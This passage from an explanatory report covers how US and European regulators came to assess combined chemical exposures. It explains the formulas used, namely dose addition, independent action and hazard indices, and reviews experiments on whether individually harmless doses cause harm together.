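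EPA then assessed four more groups of pesticides: triazines, chloroacetanilides, N-methyl carbamates and pyrethroids. It also assessed some pollutants jointly without such a specific legal duty. Its national assessment of toxic air pollutants, first published in 2002, had grown to 177 substances by 2006. One of them, acrolein, exceeded its safe concentration for most of the US population. The National Research Council pointed out that other lung irritants were therefore adding to an existing health risk, even where each was below its own limit.

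The Council called the organophosphate work one of the most detailed cumulative assessments to date, but listed several gaps. EPA had no evidence on whether the combined effect departed from simple addition. It said little about uncertainty, and its margins did not show how much harm a given exposure would cause. Monosson observed that the method also could not address combined exposure to organophosphates and arsenic, because arsenic acts differently. EPA had moved from limits for single chemicals to limits for families of chemicals, but it could still miss dangers from combinations across families.

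### Europe's slower route

European law took longer to produce an assessment of this kind. *Overview on legislation and scientific approaches for risk assessment of combined exposure* (2018), by Rotter, Beronius and colleagues, compares legal duties in Europe and North America. The European Union's 2005 regulation on pesticide residues required regulators to take account of known cumulative and synergistic effects, but only "when appropriate methods are available". Several other European laws had similar conditions, and the main law on industrial chemicals did not require assessments of mixtures.

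The condition was reasonable, since regulators can't apply a method that doesn't exist, but it also meant that nobody was breaking the law while the methods remained unfinished. Rotter and colleagues found that the wording left much open to interpretation and that most of the laws they reviewed still lacked official guidance.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, was responsible for developing methods for pesticides. It published its first two cumulative assessments in April 2020, one on acute effects on the nervous system and the other on long-term effects on the thyroid. EFSA grouped pesticides by their effect on an organ and did not require a shared mechanism, so its groups could be broader than EPA's. In both assessments it concluded, with varying degrees of certainty, that the combined risk from food was below the level at which European officials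 had agreed to consider action. That level, a margin of 100 at the 99.9th percentile, was the same one EPA had used.

Neither agency found the combined exposure unacceptable in its first pesticide assessments. This may mean that the single-chemical limits, with their generous safety factors, had been protecting people fairly well. The American result is weaker evidence for this than the European one, because EPA had spent ten years removing the worst uses before it calculated the final total.

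### What made regulators act

The table shows what prompted each of the main steps and how long it took to follow.

| Step | What prompted it | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force for the workplace formula, 1971 | Hygienists' recommendation, 1963, then a safety law in 1970 | 8 |
| EPA's mixture guidelines, 1986 | Superfund law after Love Canal, 1980 | 6 |
| Food Quality Protection Act, 1996 | Report on children's diets, 1993, and a court ruling in 1992 | 3–4 |
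| Organophosphate assessment, 2006 | The 1996 Act, with a deadline | 10 |
| First European pesticide assessments, 2020 | The 2005 residue law, without a deadline | 15 |
| EPA's guidelines for planning cumulative assessments, 2025 | EPA's own framework, 2003 | 22 |

The pace of regulation seldom depended on scientific understanding. Bliss described joint action 24 years before the hygienists wrote their formula and 57 years before Congress required EPA to apply the idea to pesticides. The European case also suggests this, because EFSA took longer than EPA had, even though it could study a finished American assessment.

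Although six steps are too few to prove that deadlines work, the longest delay in the table was for the step that no law required. The steps also differ in other ways. The chemicals in EPA's first group shared one well-understood mechanism, whereas EFSA chose harder groups and had to account for the diets of many countries. The deadline may also have had a drawback, since EPA made its decision about the Florida children before it had the measurements it wanted.

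### Where things stand in 2026

EPA had begun to consider cumulative risks beyond pesticides in the 1990s. A 1994 executive order on environmental justice called for attention to multiple exposures in poor and minority communities. In 1997, EPA's head directed every office to consider cumulative risk when planning major assessments. The 2003 framework extended cumulative assessment to stressors other than chemicals, such as poverty and stress, which can make people more vulnerable to pollution.

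EPA eventually published its guidelines on 15 January 2025, five days before a change of administration, after outside review in 2021 and public comment in 2023. They help staff decide whether to do a cumulative assessment, which chemicals and people to include, and how much detail the decision needs. They cover only planning, leave the choice of analytical methods to others, and impose no requirements. EPA still presented them as final on its website in January 2026.

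The retreat has been clearest in work on cumulative impacts, a broader idea covering the combined effects of pollution and social conditions on health and quality of life. In November 2024, EPA issued an interim framework for considering these impacts. In March 2025, it disbanded its advisory council on environmental justice, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. On 14 November 2025, it told the National Academies to stop work on a study of cumulative impacts that it had commissioned in 2023. The scientists had already released a draft of their report, so that became the final version.

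EPA gave no public explanation for the cancellation, according to NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA's Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026), a press release from campaigners who requested the records in May 2026. Their account is partisan, but Harvard's record also gives the cancellation date. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unfinished Business* (2026) reports that by September EPA had also not responded to public comments on the interim framework.

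A less conspicuous change, to how EPA produces toxicity values, may matter more for the arithmetic. Since 1985, the agency's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) has published these values for use across EPA. In April 2026, a memo by EPA's deputy administrator, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026), moved that work to the offices that write the regulations. Fotouhi argued that IRIS combined so many cautious assumptions that some "safe" levels became absurd. The memo cites criticism that the value for ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, was at least 10,000 times lower than the amount that occurs naturally in the human body.

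The memo does not mention cumulative assessment. The criticism of stacked assumptions deserves an answer, because an error of that size in one chemical's safe level would dominate any sum that included it. But adding up exposures also requires safe levels set on a common basis. If the air office and the waste office choose different safety factors for the same chemical, the same mixture could pass in one office and fail in the other. EPA's national assessment of toxic air pollutants drew on IRIS for its cancer estimates, so it could be among the first assessments affected.

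Pesticides should be less affected because EPA's pesticide office already made its own toxicity assessments, and a memo cannot change its duty under the 1996 Act to consider similar pesticides together.

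## How is the joint effect of several chemicals calculated?

EPA can't assess pesticides together by adding up the milligrams, because one pesticide may be a hundred times as potent as another. Toxicologists have two main formulas: dose addition, which treats chemicals as dilutions of one another, and independent action (also called response addition), which combines their separate effects. Both are decades old, and an EPA researcher was still presenting them in March 2025 (Broughton, 2025).

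### Mixing a chemical with itself

Suppose 10 milligrams of a substance makes half of a group of test animals ill. A technician puts some of it in bottle A and some in bottle B, then dilutes bottle B to a tenth of the strength. Half the animals will fall ill after 10 milligrams from bottle A or 100 from bottle B. Half will also fall ill after 5 milligrams from A together with 50 from B, because that contains the same total amount of the substance. Each bottle has supplied half of the dose needed:

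5/10 + 50/100 = 1

Two milligrams from A and 80 from B would work equally well, since 0.2 + 0.8 is also 1. Toxicologists write EC*x* for the concentration or dose of a chemical that has an effect of size *x* by itself, so the EC50 is 10 milligrams for bottle A and 100 for bottle B. Under dose addition, a mixture containing amounts *c*₁ to *c*ₙ of *n* chemicals has an effect of size *x* when

*c*₁/EC*x*₁ + *c*₂/EC*x*₂ + … + *c*ₙ/EC*x*ₙ = 1

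Anyone who uses this formula for different chemicals assumes that they behave like the two bottles. *Supplementary Guidance for Conducting Health Risk Assessment of Chemical Mixtures*, written for EPA by Choudhury, Cogliano and colleagues (2000), says that under this assumption one chemical is functionally a "clone" of the other. The assumption is most plausible when the chemicals act on the same target in the body, as the organophosphates do.

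On a graph with the dose of one chemical on each axis, all pairs of doses with the same predicted effect lie on a straight line. Measured pairs below the line are evidence of synergy relative to dose addition, because smaller doses produced the same effect. Pairs above the line are evidence of antagonism, a weaker joint effect than the formula predicts.

Backhaus, Blanck and Faust (2010), in *Hazard and Risk Assessment of Chemical Mixtures under REACH*, used dose addition to check a European rule for labelling products that poison aquatic life. A chemical belonged in the top category if its EC50 was 1 milligram per litre or less, and a product did if such chemicals made up at least 25% of it. A product could therefore avoid the label if 24% of it consisted of chemicals with an EC50 of 0.11 milligrams per litre and the rest was inert. By dose addition, the product's own EC50 would be 0.11/0.24,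 or 0.46 milligrams per litre, less than half the cut-off.

### Combining separate effects

Some chemicals cause the same harm by unrelated routes. One might kill a fish by damaging its gills and another by damaging its nerves. If *E*₁ to *E*ₙ are the fractions of animals that each chemical would harm by itself, independent action gives the fraction that the mixture harms as

*E* = 1 − (1 − *E*₁)(1 − *E*₂) … (1 − *E*ₙ)

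This formula also gives the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. *Background Information on the Assessment of Additivity and Interactions*, an appendix to a manual from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), has an example in which one chemical affects 8% of people and another affects 17%. Of the 92% unaffected by the first chemical, 83% are also unaffected by the second. That leaves 76.4% unaffected by either, so the mixture affects 23.6%.

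The share of people harmed by the mixture depends on whether the same people are sensitive to both chemicals. If the people most sensitive to one are also the most sensitive to the other, the share is 17%, because the 8% harmed by one chemical are all among the 17% harmed by the other. It rises to 25% if the people most sensitive to one are the least sensitive to the other, since the two groups then don't overlap.

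Regulators have often used independent action for chemicals that cause cancer. EPA traditionally assumed that lowering the dose of such a chemical makes cancer less likely but no less severe, so small risks from several chemicals add up. Ten chemicals that each carry a 1 in 100,000 risk of cancer would together carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

### Where the two formulas disagree

Two hypothetical chemicals have identical dose-response curves. Up to 10 milligrams of either has no effect. A dose of 15 milligrams harms 10% of animals, 20 harms 30%, 30 harms 60% and 40 harms 80%. The table shows the predictions when animals receive equal doses of both.

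| Dose of each chemical | Effect of either alone | Independent action | Dose addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 mg | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 15 mg | 10% | 19% | 60% |
| 20 mg | 30% | 51% | 80% |

The disagreement at 10 milligrams matters most to regulators. Under independent action, combining doses that are harmless on their own causes no harm, even if there are a hundred of them. Dose addition treats 10 milligrams of each chemical as equivalent to 20 milligrams of either, which harms 30% of the animals. Some mixtures of harmless doses are still harmless under dose addition. For example, 5 milligrams of each chemical is equivalent to 10 milligrams of either, which has no effect.

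When chemicals damage different organs, industrial hygienists have used reasoning similar to independent action. According to ATSDR, they treat such a mixture as over the limit only if at least one chemical is over its own limit. Google's rule for AI models works the same way, since only the largest ratio counts.

A chemical may also have an effect at a dose where researchers observed none. Backhaus and colleagues cite estimates that real effects of 5 to 20% can go undetected at the highest dose with no observed effect. If ten chemicals each harm 5% of animals undetected, independent action predicts that the mixture will harm about 40%. So even a regulator who is sure that the chemicals act separately can't treat undetected effects as zero.

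Dose addition gives the higher figures in the table because the curve is steep, but on a flat curve independent action gives the higher figures. Backhaus and colleagues describe tests of finasteride, a prostate drug, on developing male rats. A daily dose of 0.046 milligrams per kilogram produced 5% of the full effect, but producing 20% took 8.27 milligrams, 180 times as much. Four doses of 0.046 milligrams are one larger dose of the same drug, so dose addition must be right here. If the effect rises by the same amount with each doubling of the dose between the two measured points, the four doses together have an effect of about 9%, whereas independent action would predict 18.5%.

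Dose addition and independent action give the same result if the effect of a dose *d* is 1 − e^(−*kd*), where *k* is a constant, because multiplying the exponentials adds the doses. They differ most when each chemical causes no harm below a threshold dose and full harm above it. With *n* chemicals in equally toxic amounts, dose addition predicts harm once each reaches 1/*n* of its threshold, while independent action predicts none until a chemical reaches its whole threshold. Dose addition is therefore up to *n* times as cautious, or up to fifty times for a mixture of fifty chemicals.

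The two methods also need different data. To predict a mixture's EC50 by dose addition, a toxicologist needs the EC50 of each ingredient, however many there are. Independent action requires the effect of each ingredient at its dose in the mixture. Under independent action, if a mixture of equally harmful ingredients harms half the animals, two ingredients would each harm 29% alone, and ten would each harm 6.7%. A hundred would each harm only 0.7%, which an ordinary animal test could not detect.

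### The hazard index

Regulators seldom need to know which mixture makes half the animals ill. They want to know whether a mixture is as safe as a single chemical at its limit, so they replace EC*x* in the dose-addition formula with each chemical's safe level:

Hazard index = exposure₁/safe level₁ + exposure₂/safe level₂ + … + exposureₙ/safe levelₙ

Suppose people take in three chemicals that can damage the liver. The amounts are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day.

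| Chemical | Safe level | Exposure | Ratio | Equivalent amount of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | 12 |

Each chemical passes by a wide margin, but the hazard index is 1.2. The last column uses ATSDR's derivation to show why. If the safe levels are equally toxic doses, 50 micrograms of B is equivalent to 10 of A, so 20 micrograms of B counts as 4 of A. Likewise, 0.6 micrograms of C counts as 3 of A. People are in effect taking in 12 micrograms of A, which a regulator enforcing the limit of 10 would not allow if it were all A.

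An index of 1.2 is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't mean anyone will fall ill. If regulators set all three safe levels by dividing a no-effect dose in animals by 100, the mixture is still at about one eightieth of a no-effect dose. The index isn't a probability, and doubling it doesn't necessarily double the risk. Choudhury and colleagues advise rounding it to one significant figure, because safe levels are accurate to within a factor of ten at best. Rounding turns 1.2 into 1, so this example is borderline.

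When the proportions of a mixture stay fixed, the same reasoning gives a safe level for the whole mixture. If one component with a safe level of 20 makes up 70% of the mixture and another with a safe level of 35 makes up the other 30%, the mixture's safe level is 1/(0.7/20 + 0.3/35), or about 23. A regulator could use such a figure to limit how much contaminated fish people eat.

### Choosing the safe level

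An official safe level is based on whichever harm appears at the lowest dose, and that harm can differ from one chemical to another. When it does, adding up the ratios of exposure to safe level can exaggerate the danger to any one organ. Choudhury and colleagues show the size of this error with illustrative exposures to three phthalates, chemicals used in plastics.

| Chemical | Ratio to official safe level | Ratio to safe level for reproduction |
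|---|---|---|
| Dibutyl phthalate | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| Diethyl phthalate | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| Di(2-ethylhexyl) phthalate | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Hazard index | 2.7 | 0.8 |

Diethyl phthalate makes the most difference, because its official level is based on slower growth, and it takes a much higher dose to damage reproduction. Organ-specific levels are better for this purpose, but EPA had no plans to produce them when Choudhury and colleagues wrote. Assessors without an organ-specific level had to use the official one and risk a false alarm.

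Sarigiannis and Hansen point out in *Considering the cumulative risk of mixtures of chemicals* that safe levels also reflect judgements about missing data. Suppose two chemicals have the same no-effect dose in animals, 10 milligrams, and people take in 0.04 milligrams of each. To set the safe levels, regulators divide the no-effect dose by 100 for one chemical and by 1,000 for the other, which has been studied less. The ratios of intake to safe level are then 0.4 and 4, giving an index of 4.4, although the two chemicals looked equally toxic in tests.

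Assessors can instead calculate a point of departure index by dividing each exposure by the dose from the animal tests, adding the results, and applying a single safety factor to the total. With a factor of 100, the index in this example is 0.8. Using a single factor keeps differences in safety factors out of the comparison, but it also removes the extra caution applied to the less studied chemical, which might be more harmful than it looks. The margin of exposure that EPA calculated for organophosphates is the reciprocal of a similar sum. Two pesticides that each have a margin of 150 have a joint margin of 75, which is below the usual target of 100.

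### How far one chemical dominates

A hazard index above 1 could come from the mixture as a whole or from a single chemical that exceeds its own limit. To tell which, assessors can calculate the maximum cumulative ratio, which is the hazard index divided by the largest single ratio. It ranges from 1, when one chemical accounts for the whole index, to *n*, when *n* chemicals contribute equally. For the three liver chemicals it is 1.2/0.5, or 2.4. If the index is above 1 and the maximum cumulative ratio is larger than the index, every chemical is within its own limit, and the index exceeds 1 only because the ratios are added together.

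Conley and Flaherty (2024), in *Framework for Estimating Noncancer Health Risks Associated with Mixtures*, show why the maximum cumulative ratio is useful with a hypothetical water sample containing five PFAS, a family of persistent industrial chemicals. The chemicals' ratios are 24.00, 1.45, 0.92, 0.60 and 0.04, which add up to an index of 27.01. The maximum cumulative ratio is only 1.1, so a regulator who checked one chemical at a time would catch nearly all of the hazard.

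If the water company removes the worst chemical, the index falls to 3.01 and the maximum cumulative ratio rises to 2.1. If it also removes the next worst, the index falls to 1.56 and the ratio to 1.7. The mixture still fails at that point, even though each remaining chemical passes on its own.

In the example, the limit for the most toxic PFAS is 0.2 nanograms per litre, but the laboratory can't reliably measure that chemical below 3. Water with less than that could still have a ratio of nearly 15 from that chemical alone, so an assessor who entered zero might badly underestimate the index.

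### Converting everything into one chemical

For dioxins and related compounds, regulators convert the amount of each compound into the equally toxic amount of TCDD, the reference dioxin, and add the results. TCDD has a toxic equivalency factor of 1, and a compound a tenth as potent has a factor of 0.1. Suppose a food sample contains 2 picograms of TCDD, 30 picograms of a compound with a factor of 0.1, and 500 picograms of one with a factor of 0.001. The total is 2 + 3 + 0.5, or 5.5 picograms of TCDD equivalent, and the weakest compound contributes only 9% of it despite making up 94% of the three compounds' combined weight.

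Using a single factor for each compound is valid only if the compounds share one mechanism for all relevant effects and types of exposure. Relative potency factors have a less strict requirement because assessors can use a different factor for each effect or route of exposure. EPA used them to express doses of organophosphates as equivalent doses of methamidophos.

The assumption only partly holds for PCBs, a group of persistent industrial chemicals. Some act like dioxins, but PCBs can also cause cancer in other ways. Toxic equivalents alone would leave out that part of the risk, so Choudhury and colleagues describe a two-part calculation. It uses toxic equivalents for 13 dioxin-like PCBs and a separate cancer estimate for the rest, based on tests of similar mixtures.

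### Adjusting for interactions

None of these sums allows for chemicals that strengthen or weaken one another. In the interaction-based hazard index, assessors multiply each chemical's ratio by a weighted average of terms, one for every other chemical in the mixture. Each term has the form

*M*^(*wθ*)

Here *M* is the size of the interaction, and *w* is the strength of the evidence for it. *w* runs from 0 to 1 for synergy and is zero or negative for antagonism. *θ* measures the balance between the two chemicals. It is 1 when their ratios are equal and approaches 0 when one dominates. Each term is weighted by the other chemical's share of the index after the chemical being adjusted is removed. If there is no evidence of interaction, every term is 1 and the total is the ordinary hazard index.

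Suppose animal studies suggest that liver chemicals A and B strengthen each other, while C acts alone. Choudhury and colleagues give evidence of this quality a *w* of 0.75 and use 5 for *M* when nobody has measured the interaction. The term for A and B is then about 3.3. When an assessor adjusts A, B has a weight of 0.4/0.7 and C has a weight of 0.3/0.7, so A's ratio rises from 0.5 to

0.5 × (0.57 × 3.3 + 0.43 × 1) = 1.16

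B's ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.98, C's stays at 0.3, and the index doubles from 1.2 to 2.4. The index would be 1.9 with weak evidence (*w* = 0.5) and 3.3 with conclusive evidence.

These figures look more precise than they are. The default of 5 comes from a 1969 study of lethal doses of pairs of industrial chemicals, in which dose addition was wrong by a factor of about 5 at most. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the default lacks strong empirical support, and lethal doses are a poor guide to the effects of the amounts people usually encounter. The scoring also deliberately lets weak evidence of synergy raise the index without letting weak evidence of antagonism lower it. Each pair needs a judgement in both directions, so ten chemicals require 90 judgements, and these would still miss any effect that appears only when three chemicals are present.

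### Testing the whole mixture

All the methods so far start with a list of ingredients. Toxicologists can instead test the mixture itself, as they do with industrial waste water. The result includes the effects of unidentified ingredients and of any interactions between ingredients. It can also reveal a chemical that has no effect alone but strengthens the effects of others. Backhaus and colleagues cite a detergent ingredient that strengthened the effect of a mixture of oestrogen-like chemicals, an interaction that neither formula could have predicted.

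The main drawback of testing a whole mixture is that the result strictly applies only to that mixture. Twenty chemicals can form more than a million combinations, even at fixed doses. Regulators also can't test a mixture that doesn't exist yet, so the method is unsuitable for setting limits in advance.

Mixtures also change after they enter the environment. Choudhury and colleagues imagine equal parts of two chemicals with half-lives of one year and one hundred years. After ten years, nearly all of the short-lived chemical has gone, while most of the long-lived one remains. About half of the mixture is left, so its half-life seems to be ten years, but the remainder will last far longer than that figure suggests. A toxicity test on the original mixture would be a poor guide to the toxicity of what is left.

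ATSDR warns that the mixture people encounter usually differs from the one used to set the official safe level, even when both have the same name. It allows assessors to use data from a "sufficiently similar" mixture, but similarity can be hard to judge. Estimates of how strongly commercial PCB mixtures cause cancer vary fortyfold, from 0.04 to 1.6 on the same scale. Because animals retain the most persistent PCBs and pass them up the food chain, EPA uses a high estimate of potency for PCBs in food. It uses the lowest estimate only when chemical analysis shows that PCBs with more than four chlorine atoms make up less than 0.5% of the total.

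### Starting with a cheap screen

The methods differ greatly in the data they need and the mistakes they risk.

| Method | Data needed | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Dose addition | EC*x* of each chemical for the same effect | Wrong prediction if the chemicals act differently |
| Independent action | Effect of each chemical at its actual dose | Treating undetected effects as zero |
| Hazard index | Exposure and safe level for each chemical | False alarms from unrelated harms; missed synergy |
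| Toxic equivalency | Potency relative to a reference; a shared mechanism | Missing harms that arise in other ways |
| Interaction-based index | Evidence on every pair, in both directions | False precision |
| Whole-mixture test | A sample of the mixture | Applying the result to a different mixture |

Assessors can avoid much of this work by proceeding in tiers. *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, recommends starting with simple assumptions and stopping if the result raises no concern. A common starting assumption is that every chemical in the mixture contributes to the same harm (British Toxicology Society, *Assessment and Management of Chemical Mixtures*). Assessors collect more data only if the mixture fails this screen.

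The three liver chemicals fail this test with an index of 1.2. Assessors can then check, with little extra work, which harm each safe level protects against. Suppose regulators set C's level to protect the kidneys, and damage to the liver requires ten times the dose. C's ratio for the liver is then 0.03, and the liver index falls to 0.93. If A and B don't harm the kidneys at these doses, the kidney index is 0.3, and the assessment can end. Otherwise, assessors might replace cautious guesses about people's diets with measurements, and then study how the chemicals act in the body. These later tiers can take years, as EPA's ten years of work on organophosphates shows.

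Because a pass ends the assessment, the first screen must not underestimate any important risk, but a simple hazard index can underestimate the risk from synergy. Two chemicals with ratios of 0.4 and 0.3 have an index of 0.7 and would pass. If conclusive evidence showed that each strengthened the other by EPA's default factor of 5, the interaction-based index would be 3.4. Sarigiannis and Hansen would therefore include interactions in the hazard index. Choudhury and colleagues keep the simple index but advise caution about a result below 1 when there is some evidence of synergy.

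## Do chemicals that are harmless alone cause harm together?

Dose addition allows enough harmless doses to add up to a harmful one, while independent action does not. Until about 2000, there was little good evidence to choose between them. Monosson found that earlier reviews had reached opposing conclusions about mixtures of individually harmless doses. Walter, Consolaro and colleagues noted in *Mixture toxicity of priority pollutants at no observed effect concentrations (NOECs)* (2002) that some people still doubted such mixtures had any joint effect.

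Synergy had received more attention. In 1996, Arnold and colleagues reported that pairs of weakly oestrogenic pesticides were far more potent together than dose addition predicts. They later withdrew the result because of problems reproducing it, and many people concluded that mixtures mattered less than they had feared. But doses that are harmless alone can add up to harm without synergy, so the withdrawal didn't settle whether they do.

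### Eight weak oestrogens in yeast

The best-known test used yeast that carries the human oestrogen receptor and changes colour when a chemical activates it. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, chose eight weak oestrogens, including bisphenol A, parabens (used as preservatives) and genistein. They measured the yeast's response to each one alone and estimated the concentration of each that would produce 1% of the maximum effect. Then they mixed all eight at half those concentrations.

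At that level, no single chemical had a measurable effect, but the mixture did. Dose addition closely predicted the size of that effect, while independent action and the simple sum of the eight separate effects both underestimated it.

Kortenkamp explains in *Endocrine Disruption* that the experiment used eight chemicals because fewer might have had a joint effect too small to detect. The number needed depends on how steep the dose-response curves are. Under dose addition, the eight half-doses equal four times the 1% concentration of a single chemical. On a standard S-shaped curve with a slope of 2, that produces about 14% of the maximum effect. Each chemical alone would produce only 0.25%, and independent action predicts 2% for the mixture. With a slope of 1, both formulas predict about 4%, so the results couldn't have shown which was right. Many oestrogenic chemicals have slopes between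 1 and 2 in this test.

A companion experiment addressed the argument that synthetic oestrogens are too weak to matter beside the body's own hormone. The London group mixed 11 weak oestrogens with oestradiol, at 50,000 parts weak chemicals to one part hormone. None of the 11 had a measurable effect alone at its concentration in the mixture, but together they almost doubled the effect of the oestradiol. Dose addition predicted this result too.

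Yeast has no liver to break chemicals down and no hormone system to compensate for them. When a questioner raised a similar point, Kortenkamp agreed that the results could not simply be applied to animals.

### Chemicals that act differently

The eight oestrogens all activate the same receptor, which favours dose addition. Faust, Backhaus, Altenburger and others carried out a harder test on algae and bacteria. In 2001, they reported that dose addition accurately predicted the effect on algae of 18 triazine herbicides, which all block photosynthesis by the same mechanism. In 2003, they reported that independent action accurately predicted the effect of 16 biocides, chosen because each attacks algae by a different mechanism. Independent action had also been accurate in an earlier study of the effect of 14 dissimilar chemicals on luminous bacteria.

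The 16 biocides had a significant joint effect even when each was at a concentration estimated to cause only a 1% effect. Independent action predicts a joint effect of about 15% (1 − 0.99^16). Dose addition was the wrong formula for these biocides, but it erred modestly and on the side of caution, overestimating their toxicity by a factor of 3.2 at most, far less than the factor of 16 that is possible in theory.

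### Fish and rats

Animal experiments have also found joint effects. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* reports that a mixture of oestrogenic chemicals produced more than 50% of the maximum response, even though each chemical was at a concentration that had no effect alone.

Much of the work on rats concerns anti-androgens, chemicals that interfere with male hormones. EDF's *Anti-androgenic chemicals as a class of related substances with cumulative toxicological effects* (2022) describes an experiment by Justin Conley and colleagues at EPA. They gave pregnant rats mixtures of 15 anti-androgens while the foetuses' reproductive organs were developing. The male pups had malformations even when every chemical's dose was below its own no-effect level.

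Conley's group had published a similar experiment with 18 pesticides, phthalates and drugs in 2018. In the highest-dose group, each chemical was at a fifth of the lowest dose known to affect male pups, and every male had severe permanent defects. This is unsurprising under dose addition, because eighteen fifths add up to 3.6 effective doses. In the lowest-dose group, each chemical was at about one eightieth of that dose, yet some reproductive organs were permanently smaller. This is harder to explain, because eighteen eightieths add up to less than a quarter of an effective dose. Either the chemicals strengthened one another or the earlier single-chemical studies had missed effects at lower doses.

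Dose addition has worked fairly well in rats even for chemicals with different mechanisms. Rider and colleagues (2008) tested a mixture of seven chemicals that disrupt male development in several ways. Dose addition accurately predicted most of the effects they measured, but it underestimated how often the mixture caused undescended testes and a malformation of the penis.

Other results were negative. Schneider and colleagues (2017) gave rats three anti-androgens at their no-effect levels and found no harm that they attributed to the mixture. This is weak evidence against dose addition, because three no-effect doses may still add up to less than a harmful dose. When the researchers raised each chemical to a dose known to cause harm, some joint effects were larger than dose addition predicted.

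### What a "no-effect" level leaves out

All these experiments depend on how "no effect" is defined. Toxicologists define the no-observed-effect level as the highest dose tested at which the results do not differ significantly from those in untreated controls, so a small study can easily miss a real effect. If a dose harms 10% of animals, a group of ten will contain no harmed animals about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

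Kortenkamp gives an example from a test in which oestrogens make human breast cancer cells multiply. A curve fitted to the group's measurements for one form of the pesticide DDT showed 9% of the maximum effect at the official no-effect concentration. Poor data can also make a chemical look safer, because noisy measurements and few doses make effects harder to detect, which tends to raise the no-effect level.

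Undetected effects can add up even under independent action, so critics can object that "something from nothing" is really the sum of many small effects. That fairly describes the 16 biocides, but it doesn't fully explain the yeast result, which was larger than independent action predicted from the small effects read from the fitted curves. However, those small effects were estimates, since no laboratory could measure half of a 1% effect directly.

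The limits that regulators set for people are usually about a hundred times lower than no-effect levels. Kortenkamp calls the yeast experiment perhaps "a regulator's nightmare" and says that individually acceptable doses can have significant joint effects. That claim goes further than the experiment's results. By dose addition, it would take a hundred similar chemicals, each at such a limit, to equal one no-effect dose.

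Ito and colleagues (1995) fed rats 20 pesticides, each at its acceptable daily intake for people, and found no increase in precancerous changes in the liver. In a longer test, 40 pesticides at the same levels did not cause cancer in any organ. Dose addition would have predicted these results, although critics of low-dose mixture effects cite them. If each pesticide's limit was a hundredth of its no-effect dose, 40 pesticides at their limits add up to only 0.4 of a no-effect dose.

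### How common is synergy?

Whether chemicals strengthen one another is a separate question, and the answer depends on the baseline. Cedergreen (2014), in *Quantifying Synergy*, used dose addition as the baseline and counted a mixture as synergistic if it produced a given effect at less than half the predicted concentration. Smaller differences are hard to distinguish from experimental error. The table shows the results for pairs of chemicals, including antifoulants, which keep organisms from growing on ships' hulls.

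| Chemicals | Pairs tested | Synergistic | Within a factor of two of dose addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 194 | 7% | 88% |
| Metals | 21 | 3% | 86% |
| Antifoulants | 103 | 26% | 64% |

The 3% figure for metals can't be exact, because one pair in 21 is nearly 5%. Synergy was rarely more than tenfold. Synergy was much more common among 33 mixtures of three or four antifoulants, at 61%. Cedergreen suggests that manufacturers select ingredients that work well together, so these mixtures may be a poor guide to accidental ones.

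About 95% of the known cases of synergy between pesticides included an azole fungicide or an insecticide that blocks a particular nerve enzyme, such as an organophosphate. Both groups can interfere with the enzymes that break down other chemicals, so an azole can leave more of an insecticide in an animal's body. The herbicide atrazine instead speeds up the conversion of some organophosphates into their more toxic form.

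The same two groups also appeared in 48% of the pesticide mixtures that followed dose addition, so their presence is only a warning sign. A rough estimate from Cedergreen's combined figures is that about 13% of pairs with one of these ingredients would be synergistic, compared with less than 1% of other pairs. The real difference could be smaller or larger, because the 95% figure comes from a wider search for synergistic cases.

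### Checking a decade of claims

*Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures* (Martin, Scholze and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 1,220 experiments on all kinds of pollutants. The original researchers had reported synergy in 24% of them, antagonism in 19% and addition in 28%, and had reached other conclusions or none in the rest. Martin and colleagues picked out 557 apparent departures from addition and could recalculate 388. By the same factor-of-two rule, 65% of those 388 were additive, 20% synergistic and 15% antagonistic.

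The 78 synergistic cases make up about 6% of all the experiments. Even if the 169 claims that Martin and colleagues couldn't recalculate were all true synergy, the share would be only 20%. The errors were spread almost evenly on either side of dose addition, with a median close to zero, as expected if many of the claims reflected ordinary experimental variation. Still, the classification depends heavily on the factor-of-two rule. Under a stricter rule that allowed departures of only about 20 to 25%, just 19% of the recalculated mixtures would have counted as additive.

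The choice of baseline also made a large difference. The original researchers had used independent action for 34 mixtures. Using the same measurements, Martin and colleagues classed 21 of these as synergistic by that standard, but only 8 by dose addition.

Some of the largest departures from prediction look doubtful. In the largest in the review, five parabens together blocked a male hormone receptor in cells at a hundredth of the predicted concentration. Comparable studies of mixtures that included parabens found no such departure. In another experiment, two organophosphates were 50 times as potent as predicted, but the usual explanation requires enzymes that the purified test material did not contain.

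Other cases of synergy are more convincing. Under field conditions, the fungicide prochloraz and the insecticide esfenvalerate together immobilised water fleas at about a thirtieth of the predicted concentration, and the synergy occurred at levels found in the environment. In rats, a mixture of four anti-androgens caused penile malformations at a quarter of the predicted dose. Other signs of hormone disruption in the same animals, such as retained nipples, followed dose addition, so a mixture can be synergistic for one kind of harm and additive for another.

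There is much less evidence on low doses in mammals. According to Martin and colleagues, a 2011 review by Boobis and others found that synergy at low doses never exceeded a factor of four, but only six studies had usable estimates. Martin and colleagues found no later animal study that added a case of synergy at low doses. A broader search covering 2000 to 2020 found 68 studies of low-dose mixtures in mammals. Only seven had designs that could test the additive formulas directly, and three of those reported effects significantly larger than predicted. Seven studies are too few to estimate how common synergy is, but they are a reason not to assume that it disappears at low doses.

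The recalculations also leave out chemicals that do nothing alone but strengthen others, so they can't show how often that happens.

### Forty-two chemicals in human cells

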